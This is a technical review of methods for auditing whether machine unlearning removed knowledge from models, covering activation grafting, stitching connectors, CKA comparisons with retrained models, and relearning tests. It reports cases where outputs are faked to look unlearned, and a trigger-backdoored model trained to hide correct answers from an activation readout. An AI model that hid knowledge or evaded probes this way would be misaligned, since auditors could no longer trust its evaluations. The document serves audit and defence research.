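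The same problem arises when an auditor uses a second model that was trained on the forgotten material. Suppose the audited model has lost Hina Ameen's name but can still represent "geology author born in Karachi". A second model that never learned the name could only guess it, but one that did learn it may produce it from this description alone, and the auditor will then wrongly conclude that the audited model remembers it.

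With two unrelated models, the map could also supply the answer, because an affine map can memorise a few hundred pairs. If the auditor fits it on the forgotten questions, the map can learn to send each question to an activation that the reader decodes as the correct answer. The auditor should therefore fit the map only on questions about other authors, ideally ones that both models have learned.

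The experiment falls short of an audit in two ways. Kim and colleagues took the grafted activations from the model before unlearning, so the result shows that the method can detect knowledge that is certainly present, but not what an unlearned model retains. Both models were also fine-tuned from the same Llama base and had almost the same coordinates, so the graft needed no map between them. Using a second model from another family would raise all the alignment problems described earlier.

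### When the recovered answer could come from the donor

In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) used an original model as the donor, which supplies the activations, and three unlearned versions of it as readers. They then ran controls to find out where the recovered answers came from. On 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, the original model answered 65.0% correctly, and the versions unlearned with RMU, ELM and SimNPO answered 30.3%, 24.2% and 46.0% correctly.

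All three unlearned models scored between 62% and 66% when the original model's activations replaced their own. This does not prove that the unlearned models had kept the knowledge, because the original model never lost it and contributed to every answer.

The most useful control shuffled the answer options. The original model received the same question with the options reordered so that the correct answer had a different letter, and the unlearned model received the original model's activations. The combination chose the correct letter for the shuffled version 61% to 64% of the time and the correct letter for the unshuffled version 11% to 13% of the time. The second rate is about what we would expect if the remaining answers were spread evenly over the other three letters.

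Sharma and Trivedi conclude that the donor's activations supply the answer. The control shows that the answer depends on the donor's input, but it doesn't show which model worked out the answer. Because the researchers replaced the activations at every position, the unlearned model's later layers received nothing from the unshuffled question. The result would have been the same if the donor had supplied only a clear representation of the shuffled question and those later layers had then answered it from their own weights. High accuracy after this kind of graft is therefore compatible with both good and bad unlearning.

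An auditor can separate these explanations by making sure that one of the two models never learned the facts:

| Donor | Reader | If the combination does better than guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Never-learned model | The donor's activations carry the answer, so the test can detect it. |
| Original model | Audited model | Either model may have supplied the answer. |
| Never-learned model | Audited model | The audited model's later layers still hold the knowledge. |
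| Audited model | Never-learned model | The audited model's earlier layers still produce the answer. |

Only the last two combinations test the audited model, and they test different parts of it. An auditor who tries only the last one could pass a model whose early layers can no longer represent the question but whose later layers still hold the facts.

Sharma and Trivedi also looked for retained knowledge without a donor, by training linear probes on each model's own activations. One kind of probe predicted the letter of the correct answer, and another judged each option separately as correct or incorrect. Guessing gives about 25% accuracy.

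| Model | Own answers | Probe for the letter | Probe for each option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| RMU | 30% | 33% | 48% |
| ELM | 24% | 32% | 51% |
| SimNPO | 46% | 53% | 59% |

The RMU and ELM models appear to retain almost none of the knowledge when tested with the letter probe, but a good deal when tested with the option probe. The option probe may partly rely on superficial cues to the correct answer, such as its length, and measuring how much would require a model that never learned the material. Sharma and Trivedi judge that these models retain some of the knowledge even without the donor, and that the amount depends on the unlearning method. This finding bears more directly on retention than the much higher scores after grafting do.

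Two other controls in the same work are worth copying. In tests of how chat models respond to requests, random noise as large as the difference between donor and reader barely changed the reader's behaviour, so the size of the disturbance could not explain the effect of a graft. Activations from an unrelated text produced gibberish in at least 93% of cases. If noise, unrelated text and the real graft all give similar results, the auditor has not measured anything about the concept.

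### How a trained connector can mislead

When the two models have different coordinates, stitching them together requires a connector. The auditor could use the alignment map from the previous step, but researchers have often trained the connector for the final task instead, with both models frozen. If the stitched model performs as well as the receiving model alone, they have taken this as a sign that the two models represent similar information.

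Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show that this inference fails. In one experiment, they used a first network trained to classify plain patches of colour and a second trained to recognise grey handwritten digits. They trained a connector between the two so that red patches came out as one digit, green patches as another, and so on. The combination reached 100% accuracy at every layer they tried, higher than the digit network's 99% on its own task, although none of the images contained a digit.

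Smith and colleagues then replaced the first network with clusters of random vectors, one cluster per class, and connected these to a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy was below 5% with the noise connected at the two earliest points in the network, 97% at the next point and 100% after that. They also connected the first part of an ImageNet network to the last part of one that recognises birdsong. At the final layer, the combination scored 88%, compared with 78% for the birdsong network on its own task.

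A little algebra explains these results. Let m₁, …, m_k be the average activations of k classes in the first network, and let r₁, …, r_k be activations that the second network assigns to those classes. A linear connector A has to satisfy

A mᵢ = rᵢ for every i

This is always possible if none of the averages is a weighted sum of the others, as is nearly always true of ten averages in a space with hundreds of coordinates. This holds whether the clusters represent colours, photographs or noise. When Smith and colleagues increased the noise within each cluster, so that the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell.

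Colour predicted the label in these experiments, so it would be wrong to conclude that the first network had represented digits. In the gender audit, a connector trained until the second model outputs the right gender could likewise rely on profession alone.

Smith and colleagues point out that a failed stitch is also ambiguous, because the representations may be impossible to match linearly or the training may have failed to find a good connector.

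### Matching activations instead of answers

Training the connector to reproduce the second model's activations, without using task labels, avoids some of these problems. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compare this approach, direct matching, with training for the task, called task loss matching. Let f be the first network up to the connection, g the second network up to the same point, and g′ the rest of the second network. With connector T, input x and label y, the two methods minimise the averages of

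task loss matching: loss(g′(T(f(x))), y)
direct matching: ‖T(f(x)) − g(x)‖

Task loss matching and direct matching were both tested on image classifiers, using connections between layers of the same network. Each layer should be most similar to itself, since a connector from a layer to itself can be perfect by changing nothing. Direct matching ranked the layer itself first every time, while task loss matching did so only 64% of the time in one architecture and 24% in another.

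Balogh and Jelasity argue that training for the task produces activations that happen to lead to the right label but are unlike any the second model normally computes. An auditor could check for this by comparing the translated activations with the second model's usual ones.

Direct matching did less well at finding corresponding layers in separately trained networks. It identified the correct layer 66% of the time in one architecture, compared with 35% for task loss matching. In vision transformers, the figures were only 12% and 10%. Language models are also transformers, so an auditor shouldn't assume direct matching solves the problem.

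Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found another weakness. They added coloured pixels to photographs so that the colour predicted the class. Neither network had seen such pixels in training. They measured how much the stitched model's agreement with the second network dropped when they swapped the colours between classes. A large drop means that the connector relies on the pixels. Every standard method, including direct matching, had this problem.

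Direct matching can use a cue that the second network never learned. The second network's activations encode the class, and the pixel predicts the class, so the connector can lower its error by using the pixel. A refitted map that uses profession to predict the second model's gender score makes the same mistake.

Their remedy changes the inputs on which the connector learns:

1. Take a photograph x and an image of random noise.
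2. Adjust the noise until the first network represents it almost exactly as it represents x. Call the result x′.
3. Fit the connector so that the translated activation of x′ matches the second network's response to x′.
4. Test the connector on ordinary photographs.

If the two networks rely on the same features, x′ will resemble x to both. Otherwise, x′ will probably still look like noise to the second network, and the connector will have nothing useful to learn. This greatly reduced the use of the coloured pixels, often to almost nothing, but it does not help if the connector learns from the true labels, because those stay the same when x′ replaces x.

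The experiments cover only image classifiers, and Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of similarity to check their results against. The method would also be hard to apply to text, because words cannot be changed in small steps as pixels can, and two language models usually divide text into different tokens.

### Controls for reading text

An auditor can use a simpler version of the same idea by writing two versions of each biography that differ only in gender, with different first names and pronouns but the same profession and style. If w is the second model's gender direction, the quantity of interest is the average of

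w · [T(h_A(x_woman)) − T(h_A(x_man))]

over all the pairs. In the example where only profession survives the erasure, both versions of a nurse's biography get the same score, so the difference is zero. The ordinary test would have reported 80% accuracy.

These pairs test only the cues that the auditor changes, so they would miss a model that infers gender from an unchanged cue, such as a women's college. Large differences in opposite directions might also cancel out in the average, so the auditor should examine the spread of the differences too.

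An untrained network is a useful control when checking for unlearned facts. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests measuring unwanted learning in a connector by stitching from a network with random weights. Such a network has learned no facts, so if a connector fitted to its activations lets the second model answer as many questions as one fitted to the audited model's activations, the answers must come from the connector or the second model. The control works less well for gender, because an untrained network still passes on some information about the words in its input, including "he" and "she".

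### Transfer between image generators

Researchers can sometimes recover an erased concept from an image generator by searching for an input embedding (a list of numbers that takes the place of a word) that makes the model draw the concept. Embeddings or prompts recovered from one model sometimes work in others.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the models in these tests are often edited versions of the same Stable Diffusion release. They share most of their weights and often the component that processes the prompt, so they aren't independent. Also, if the search uses example images of the concept, the resulting embedding may describe those images in enough detail for a capable generator to draw them even if it hasn't kept the concept. As with a trained connector, the auditor would need to run the same search on a model that never learned the concept.

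### No complete audit so far

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the whole audit with an independently trained second model. Kim and colleagues used a reader model that had never learned the concept, but they took activations from a model before unlearning, and both models came from the same base. Sharma and Trivedi used unlearned models as the readers rather than as the models being audited, and they leave models without a shared training history to future work. Gorbett and Jana connected Qwen to Llama, which are independent enough, but no concept had been erased from either.

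The missing experiment would not be especially expensive, because TOFU's authors are invented and researchers can fine-tune open models on them. It might go like this:

1. Fine-tune a Llama model on all 200 authors, keep a copy, and then unlearn ten of the authors.
2. Fine-tune a Qwen model on the other 190 authors only.
3. Fit a map from Llama to Qwen on questions about those 190 authors.
4. Translate the unlearned model's activations for questions about the ten forgotten authors, and let the Qwen model's later layers complete the answers.
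5. Repeat the test with the copy from before unlearning, and with a Llama model that never learned the ten authors.

The main obstacle may well be that the Qwen model might not be able to name the ten authors even from the translated activations of the copy from before unlearning. The map was fitted on 190 other authors, so it has to translate names that were not in its anchor data.

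## Comparing the audited model with models that never learned the concept

Suppose the second model's probe identifies gender correctly for 62% of the translated biographies, when guessing would give 50%. Whether this counts as a failed erasure depends on the same test's results for models that never learned gender.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test a formal version of the usual standard for unlearning, a model retrained without the forgotten data. In its simplest form, an unlearning method meets the standard at level ε if, for every set S of possible models,

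Pr(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(retrained model is in S)

and the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε is zero, no test can tell unlearned models from retrained ones. To check a method, they repeatedly train a model on a random half of some candidate batches of data, unlearn that half, and guess from the result which batches the model had once seen. After perfect unlearning, the guesses would be right half the time, and a higher success rate gives a lower bound on ε. The bounds were very small for methods that come with a mathematical guarantee, but often exceeded 50 for methods without one.

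A large bound refutes a claim of unlearning, but a small bound may just be the result of a poor guesser. The audit also takes many rounds of training, so an outsider with only the finished model cannot run it.

Checks that take fewer resources mostly examine outputs. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) demonstrates that a provider can make a model's outputs look unlearned while leaving its representations as they were. An auditor with access to activations can compare those representations with the ones in a model that never learned the concept.

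### Centred kernel alignment

The usual measure for this comparison is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let the rows of X be the audited model's representations of n inputs, with the average subtracted, and let the rows of Y be the reference model's representations of the same inputs. XXᵀ is then an n × n table of dot products, which records how similar the audited model makes each pair of inputs. CKA compares the two models' tables:

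CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. Each norm in the denominator is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if the products in the numerator sum to zero. It needs no alignment map because each dot product uses only one model's coordinates. Rotating a model's representations or scaling them all equally leaves the score unchanged, but stretching a single direction usually changes it.

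For example, suppose two models represent the same four biographies: a female nurse, a female surgeon, a male nurse and a male surgeon. The first model represents gender as ±1 on one coordinate and profession as ±1 on another. The second never learned gender and has only the profession coordinate. The CKA between them is 16/(4√32), or about 0.71.

If an eraser shrinks the first model's gender coordinate to ±0.1, the CKA rises to 0.99995, but a probe can still predict gender perfectly. CKA depends mostly on the directions with the most variance, so a high score can't rule out that the concept remains in a low-variance direction.

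### Ten retrained models as a reference

Two retrained models also differ from each other, so the auditor needs to know how much variation is normal. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, measured this for image classifiers. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and removed one class from a classifier with several unlearning methods. The procedure was as follows:

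1. Train ten models without the forgotten class, each with a different random seed.
2. Calculate the CKA between every pair of these models on images of the forgotten class. The range of scores gives a reference interval.
3. Calculate the unlearned model's average CKA with the ten models.
4. Resample the ten models 10,000 times with replacement, and record how often the unlearned model's score falls outside the interval.
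5. Report "detected" if this happens at least 95% of the time, "no signature" if it happens at most 5% of the time, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

They resample whole models because the 45 pairs are not independent, as each model belongs to nine of them.

The interval for CKA on the forgotten class ran from 0.777 to 0.836. Another retrained model, which they had held out of the reference group, scored 0.800 and fell outside only 0.09% of the time. The unlearned models scored much lower:

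| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class | CKA with retrained models | Accuracy of a new linear probe on forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.580 | 98.2% |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.800 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 46.0% |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 0.627 | 83.4% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 | 74.7% |

None of the four unlearned models classified any image of the forgotten class correctly, so all four would pass an output test. But all four were "detected" on this CKA measure. SSD was barely closer to the retrained models than the original model was, and SCRUB and Amnesiac were further away.

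Yong and colleagues applied five other measures. One compares the directions in which unlearning and retraining move the average representation. On the forgotten class, SCRUB moved it in almost the same direction as retraining, with a cosine similarity of 0.93. On the other nine classes the similarity was −0.28, compared with 0.54 for the held-out retrained model. SCRUB had therefore disturbed the classes it was supposed to leave alone, even though its accuracy on them was 99%.

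The rule is deliberately one-sided. A score outside the interval is evidence that the model differs from a retrained one, but a score inside it doesn't prove that it matches one, because the measure may miss the difference that matters. The shrunken gender coordinate, for example, would pass easily. False alarms are also possible, especially with several measures. The held-out retrained model was "inconclusive" on one of the six measures, falling outside the interval for that measure 18% of the time.

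### How many reference models are enough

Training the ten reference models on small photographs took little compute, just under one hour on a single graphics processor. The models started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 classes. If they all started from the same pretrained weights, they are more alike than models with separate random starts would be, and the interval is probably too narrow for an audit that uses fully independent models.

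An auditor of a large model might be able to afford only a few reference models. Suppose ten models that never learned the concept have an average gender score of 62%, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. If scores are roughly normally distributed, an eleventh such model would score within about 7 points of the average 95% of the time. With only three reference models and the same average and standard deviation, that range widens to about 15 points, so an audited model would have to score above about 77% to exceed it. With a single reference model, the auditor cannot estimate the variation.

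Gender poses a more basic problem because it has no natural forget set. Someone must decide which data a model learns gender from before anyone can build the reference models. An auditor might train a small model on text with neutral names and pronouns, but that model would learn a different language from the one the audited model learned.

### A difference from retraining is not the same as residual information

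The probe results in the table don't follow the CKA scores. POUR-P had the highest CKA of the four unlearned models, and the probe also found the most information about the forgotten class in it. SCRUB had a much lower CKA, but the probe did about as well on it as on a retrained model. Amnesiac was by far the furthest from the retrained models, yet it did not recover the class in any of three relearning tests. A low CKA may therefore mean that unlearning damaged or rearranged the representations, without showing how much of the concept is left.

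The models can also differ because the retrained model has learned something new. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, prove that deleting even a tiny fraction of the data can cause this. In their construction, one feature (the shortcut) predicts the label throughout the data. A second, more complicated feature predicts it correctly in the data to be kept and backwards in the data to be deleted.

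Suppose the deleted part is 1% of the data. The second feature's value, multiplied by the label (±1), is 0.01 for the 99% of examples that stay and −0.99 for the 1% that go. The average is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

so the original model learns only the shortcut. After the deletion the average is 0.01, and a model retrained for long enough relies mainly on the second feature, which the original never had. An unlearned model that still relies on the shortcut differs greatly from the retrained one, but it may have kept nothing that came specifically from the deleted data.

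They therefore measure missing features (those the retrained models have but the unlearned model lacks) separately from extra features (those only the unlearned model has). Because individual features vary between seeds, they compare groups of models. In one experiment, they deleted 20% of the training images and examined the models' features on pictures of flowers. The score for missing features was 0.049 for the original model and between 0.050 and 0.160 for eight unlearning methods, so by this measure the original model was closest to the retrained models, even though it had unlearned nothing. An auditor looking for residue should concentrate on the extra features and check that the original model also has them.

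### Models can recognise classes they never saw

In the table, a probe on the retrained model identified 45% of the images in a class that was absent from the model's CIFAR-10 training data, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. The probe learned the label from its own training images, so the model only had to represent images of that class differently from the others, which it can do with features it learned from other classes.

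*Forgotten but Recognizable* (Cai, Kim and Joo, 2026) found the same thing across 66 combinations of dataset, network and number of forgotten classes. On CIFAR-100, a linear probe recognised the forgotten classes 75.5% of the time in retrained models and 4.6% of the time in a network with random weights. The probe did better on models that were more accurate overall. If this also holds for language models, a more capable never-learned model will probably reveal more about a concept its developers excluded.

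This changes how an auditor should interpret probes of unlearned models. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes recover nearly the original accuracy from many unlearned models, and concludes that the methods often fail to remove the information. But when the researchers removed one class from CIFAR-100, the probe's accuracy on that class was 75% for the original model, 85% for a model retrained without it and between 67% and 79% for the unlearned models. The probe therefore recovered less from every unlearned model than from a model that had never been trained on the class. When they removed 20 classes from a larger collection, the retrained model scored 30% and the unlearned models between 55% and 64%, which is much better evidence that unlearning failed.

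The reference score also depends on how the investigator trains the probe and on which class is missing. For models retrained without one CIFAR-10 class, Gao and colleagues report 77%, while Yong and colleagues report 45%. An auditor therefore has to run the same probe on the reference models and the audited one rather than take a reference score from the literature.

Whether a never-learned model is the right standard depends on what the company promised. Cai and colleagues give the example of a service that releases face representations and deletes one person on request. Retraining without that person's photographs removes the photographs' influence on the model. But a customer who has other photographs of the person can still train a classifier on the released representations to recognise that person. Even perfect retraining would therefore not fulfil a promise that nobody could do this.

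To keep this stricter promise, they edit each representation of a forgotten class so that it resembles a typical member of some remaining class in average and spread. New classifiers then rarely recognised the forgotten classes. A model edited this way would look very different from a retrained one, so a test for consistency with retraining would probably flag it.

### Comparing with the original model instead

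An auditor who can't get retrained models may compare the unlearned model with the original instead. This shows how much the model changed, but not whether the change resembles forgetting. *Erase at the Core* (2026) describes earlier work which argued that an unlearned model's representations should diverge from the original's. However, breaking the model is an easy way to make them diverge. UNSIR, one of the methods that Yong and colleagues tested, reduced accuracy on the nine remaining classes to 28% and produced representations with almost no resemblance to a retrained model's.

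A more informative comparison asks what the two models' representations have in common. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, let Y record whether a text belongs to the forget set, and let B and U be its representations in the original and unlearned models. They split the information about Y as follows:

I(Y; B) = information only in B + redundant information
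I(Y; U) = information only in U + redundant information

Redundant information is what either representation would supply alone, and they interpret it as knowledge that survived. They count information found only in B as successfully unlearned. (A further part, synergy, is available only from the two representations together.)

The redundant part is estimated with two logistic regressions, each trained to predict Y from one model's last hidden layer. A penalty pushes them to give the same prediction for each text. The estimate is the entropy of Y minus the regressions' average loss, so it is high only if both can predict Y accurately while agreeing.

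Redundant information was measured in three families of language model, using the invented authors in TOFU. It was 0.39 to 0.45 bits after gradient ascent, 0.07 to 0.09 after RMU and at most 0.003 for retrained models. Its correlation with how easily two kinds of attack could recover the forgotten material was 0.45 to 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data.

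The individual figures are only approximate. The information only in B and the redundant information should add up to the information in the original model, so the total should be the same for every unlearning method. For Llama it is 0.63 bits with gradient ascent and 0.89 with RMU, so at least some of the estimates must be well off. The estimate is also a lower bound, so a low value doesn't prove that little information remains.

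A second concern is that Y records only membership. If a method pushed every forgotten text to the same point, anyone could read membership from the unlearned model, and the redundancy could be high even if all the facts were gone. RMU works roughly this way, so its low scores are surprising. This would be less of a problem for the gender audit, where Y would be gender itself, but the auditor would again have to balance the biographies by profession.

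### A test of whether the requested change happened

Zhou and colleagues also compare the original with the unlearned model, in a procedure called Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV). For each forgotten image, RUV takes four measurements:

- how much the set of most active units changes
- the cosine distance between the old and new representations
- how many of the image's nearest neighbours change
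- how far the image's similarity to others of its class falls, relative to what is normal in each model

Any further training would change these measurements, so RUV also takes them for an equal number of retained images and subtracts the retained average from the forgotten average. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, it shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" many times and recalculates all four gaps. It then expresses each real gap in standard deviations of the shuffled gaps. RUV accepts the unlearning if the second-largest result exceeds a threshold, which means at least two of the four must exceed it. It sets the threshold by applying the same rule to the shuffles.

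Accuracy averaged 98.9% for requests to forget a class and 94.9% for requests to forget individual images, across three image collections and six methods. RUV also rejected more than 99% of models in which only the outputs had been made to look unlearned. It was fairly good at rejecting models changed in other ways, such as those that had unlearned the wrong images.

These accuracies count a verdict as correct if RUV accepts a model on which the provider ran an unlearning method. The methods include SCRUB, SSD and Amnesiac, and for each of these RUV accepted at least 98% of the models that had been made to forget a CIFAR-10 class. Yong and colleagues found that the same three methods, on the same dataset and type of network, produced models that differed from retrained ones on every measure. The results are compatible because RUV tests whether a targeted change took place, not whether the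 information is gone. When a provider removed only 75% of the images it was supposed to forget and then retrained, RUV still accepted the result 84% of the time for requests to forget a class and 65% for requests to forget individual images. An auditor could use RUV to catch a provider that did nothing, but would need other evidence that the removal was complete.

### Language models pretrained on filtered data

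Retraining a large language model ten times for one audit is impractical, but researchers have trained a few models without data on particular subjects for other reasons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts about hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a classifier to restore harmless documents in the final phase of training.

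The developers released the filtered and unfiltered models and suggest using them to study unlearning. An auditor could use unlearning to remove hazardous biology knowledge from the unfiltered model, translate its activations and those of a filtered model into the same second model, and compare the scores. The filtered and unfiltered models share an architecture and most of their training data, so the filtered model is about as close to a retrained reference as an outsider can get at this size.

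The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. They scored at chance on hazardous biology when they rated each answer without seeing the others. But on ordinary multiple-choice questions, they scored slightly higher than unfiltered models treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles the activations for harmful texts. A model that scores lower than one that never learned the concept may therefore still have the knowledge but suppress it.

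Multiple-choice tests also overstate what models know. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard set of questions, compared with 25% for guessing. The lowest score that Sharma and Trivedi's option probe reached on unlearned models was 48%, so answer length could account for most of it.

The filtered models could answer questions about hazardous biology when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. They lacked particular facts but could still represent and reason about the subject. An auditor who includes the answer in the test text would therefore find the concept even in a model that never learned it.

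These models have some weaknesses as references. The researchers chose to filter too much rather than too little, so the models also lack some harmless science, which would explain some of their differences from an unlearned model. The suite varies the filtering and the safeguards but does not appear to include many models trained with the same recipe and different random seeds, so it can't provide the kind of interval that Yong and colleagues used.

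Filtering may also miss some material on the subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes that it is hard to label documents accurately across a whole training set. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed absent from their training data, and that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents. *DETER* (2026), which studies medicine in models of up to a billion parameters, reports that learning can persist even with sophisticated filtering. Teaching a model medicine afterwards was much harder when developers had both filtered the data and suppressed the subject during pretraining than when they had only filtered the data. An auditor should therefore test whether a filtered model knows the concept before treating it as a model that never learned it.

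Better reference models are practical to train when the company taught the model the material during fine-tuning. The auditor can start from the same base model and repeat the fine-tuning several times without the forgotten examples, as Yong and colleagues suggest. This works for a customer database added last month, for example, but not for a home address that the base model learned from the web.

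## Testing a pass by retraining and other attempts at recovery

A model can pass every test of its activations and still hold in its weights the material it was meant to forget. To check for this, an auditor can train the model a little further and see whether the material comes back.

### Why a clean reading can be wrong

Activations depend on the input as well as the weights. Suppose that one part of a layer outputs

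g(x)·a

where a encodes somebody's home address, which the weights store, and g(x) is a gate that equals 1 or 0 depending on the prompt x. If unlearning closes the gate for every question the auditor asks, this part outputs zero whatever the address is. No probe or second model can find an address in a zero, but a few steps of training may open the gate again.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, built a model with a similar gap. Dingeto's method reads from a model's activations which option in a multiple-choice question the model treats as correct. Dingeto trained the test model to answer correctly when the prompt contained a trigger and wrongly otherwise, and also penalised any sign of the right answer that the readout could use. With the trigger, the model answered 71% of the questions correctly and the readout found the right option 83% of the time. Without the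 trigger, the readout was right 34% of the time, close to its 31% on questions the model could not answer, and a nonlinear probe did no better.

The weights were the same in both cases, so the clean reading missed information the model still contained. Without the trigger, the model answered correctly only 11% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Some activations that the readout did not cover must therefore still have depended on the right answer.

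### Measuring what retraining recovers

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in terms of the weights. Suppose a model learned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the year given in the training data, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the fact if

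I(U(θ); Y) = 0

In other words, if the training data had given the other year, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining.

Earlier relearning tests often trained the model on the forgotten facts themselves and counted the steps until it knew them again. This training can teach the facts afresh, and it is unclear how few steps would prove that the model still had them. Deeb and Roger avoid the first problem by training on some of the facts and testing on others. With a control added, the test works like this:

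1. Divide the forgotten facts at random into a set T for training and a set V for scoring. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing those in T doesn't help anyone guess those in V.
2. Train the audited model briefly on T.
3. Score it on V.
4. Give the original model and a never-learned model the same training, and score them on V too.

The training never includes the answers in V, so a large improvement on V suggests that the weights already held them. The never-learned model shows how much improvement to expect for other reasons. For example, training on T might teach a model the question format, or that the longest option is often correct. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations introduce substantial new information into the model.

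The following figures are invented to illustrate the calculation. A company has unlearned 1,000 facts, and the auditor puts 800 in T and 200 in V. Each question has four options.

| Model | Score on V before training on T | Score on V after training on T |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 80% |
| Audited | 27% | 66% |
| Never-learned | 25% | 31% |

The audited model gained 39 points, but the never-learned model gained 6 from the same training. Using the scores after training, the share of the knowledge that came back is

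(audited − never-learned) / (original − never-learned) = (66 − 31) / (80 − 31) ≈ 71%

With 200 questions, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 5 points. A gap of 35 points is therefore clear evidence of retained knowledge, but a gap of 5 points could easily be chance. If the auditor reports the best result from several training settings, they need to give the never-learned model the same number of attempts.

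Splitting the data doesn't work for gender, because what a model learns about women from the biographies in T also helps it with those in V. Deeb and Roger make the same point about skills such as coding. In these cases, the auditor has to compare learning speeds instead.

The auditor can also repeat the second-model reading after training the audited model on T. If the answers in V now show up in its translated activations, but not in those of a model that never learned the concept and was also retrained on T, the first reading missed something. Training may have shifted the coordinates, so the auditor would need to recheck the map on the control concepts.

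### The first large recovery result

Deeb and Roger applied their test mainly to Llama 3 8B, using dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions and questions about hazardous subjects. They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the text to forget with ordinary training on the text to keep. To test for facts rather than a particular wording, they ran the unlearning on plain text and the retraining on multiple-choice questions. T had 628 questions and V had 157.

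They report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Even at a strength that reduced accuracy on other material to 25%, RMU left much of the knowledge of the historical dates recoverable.

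The recovery rate does not subtract what a never-learned model would score. In the invented example, the never-learned model would have a recovery rate of 31/80, or 39%, even though it had nothing to recover. A recovery rate of 88% would therefore mean that about 80% of the knowledge came back.

Deeb and Roger ran a never-learned control for only one set of facts, the birth years of invented people. The control, a model that had never seen these birth years, scored at most 31.2% after the same training. They then fine-tuned a model on the birth years and used three methods to unlearn them. The recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model scored close to 100%, the control's recovery rate would be about 31%, so those two methods may have removed nearly all of what the model had learned about the birth years.

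Facts added by fine-tuning therefore seem easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, although the evidence comes from only one dataset. A method that passes an audit rehearsed on invented authors, as in TOFU, may thus fail on knowledge from pretraining.

They also built a harder case, in which they trained the first half of a model's layers on the birth years and applied unlearning only to the second half. They targeted only some of the invented people. Unlearning cut accuracy on those people from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. Even so, they warn that a model could pass the test if unlearning had hidden each fact in a different part of the network.

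### Retraining mostly reverses changes in dominant components

Knowing which changes last would help an auditor. Siddiqui et al. (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found that the distance between the original and unlearned weights helps predict resistance to relearning. In their tests, a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten data stayed at 50% accuracy on that data, while many unlearned models regained accuracy on it.

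Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at activations instead. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forgotten texts vary most (the dominant components) and least (the minor components). Let h_o, h_u and h_r be a text's representation in the original model, after unlearning and after retraining. For a component v_k, the recovery ratio is

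[(h_u − h_r)·v_k] / [(h_u − h_o)·v_k]

A ratio of 1 means retraining completely reversed the change along that component. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. The much smaller changes to the minor components were harder to reverse.

They explain this with an approximate formula:

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T_r)

Here σ_k² is the variance along the component, T_r is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If cσ_k²T_r is 3 for a dominant component, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, the same training reverses 3%. The derivation treats the network as approximately linear in its weights and assumes that the retraining texts vary along the same dominant components as the forgotten texts.

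Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the average and the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning objective, so that the objective acts mainly on minor components. They combined MCU with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers to be perpendicular to the original outputs. They also combined it with an older technique, CIR, which removes dominant components from the weight updates. On questions about hacking, where the original model scored 57.6%, the results were as follows:

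| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
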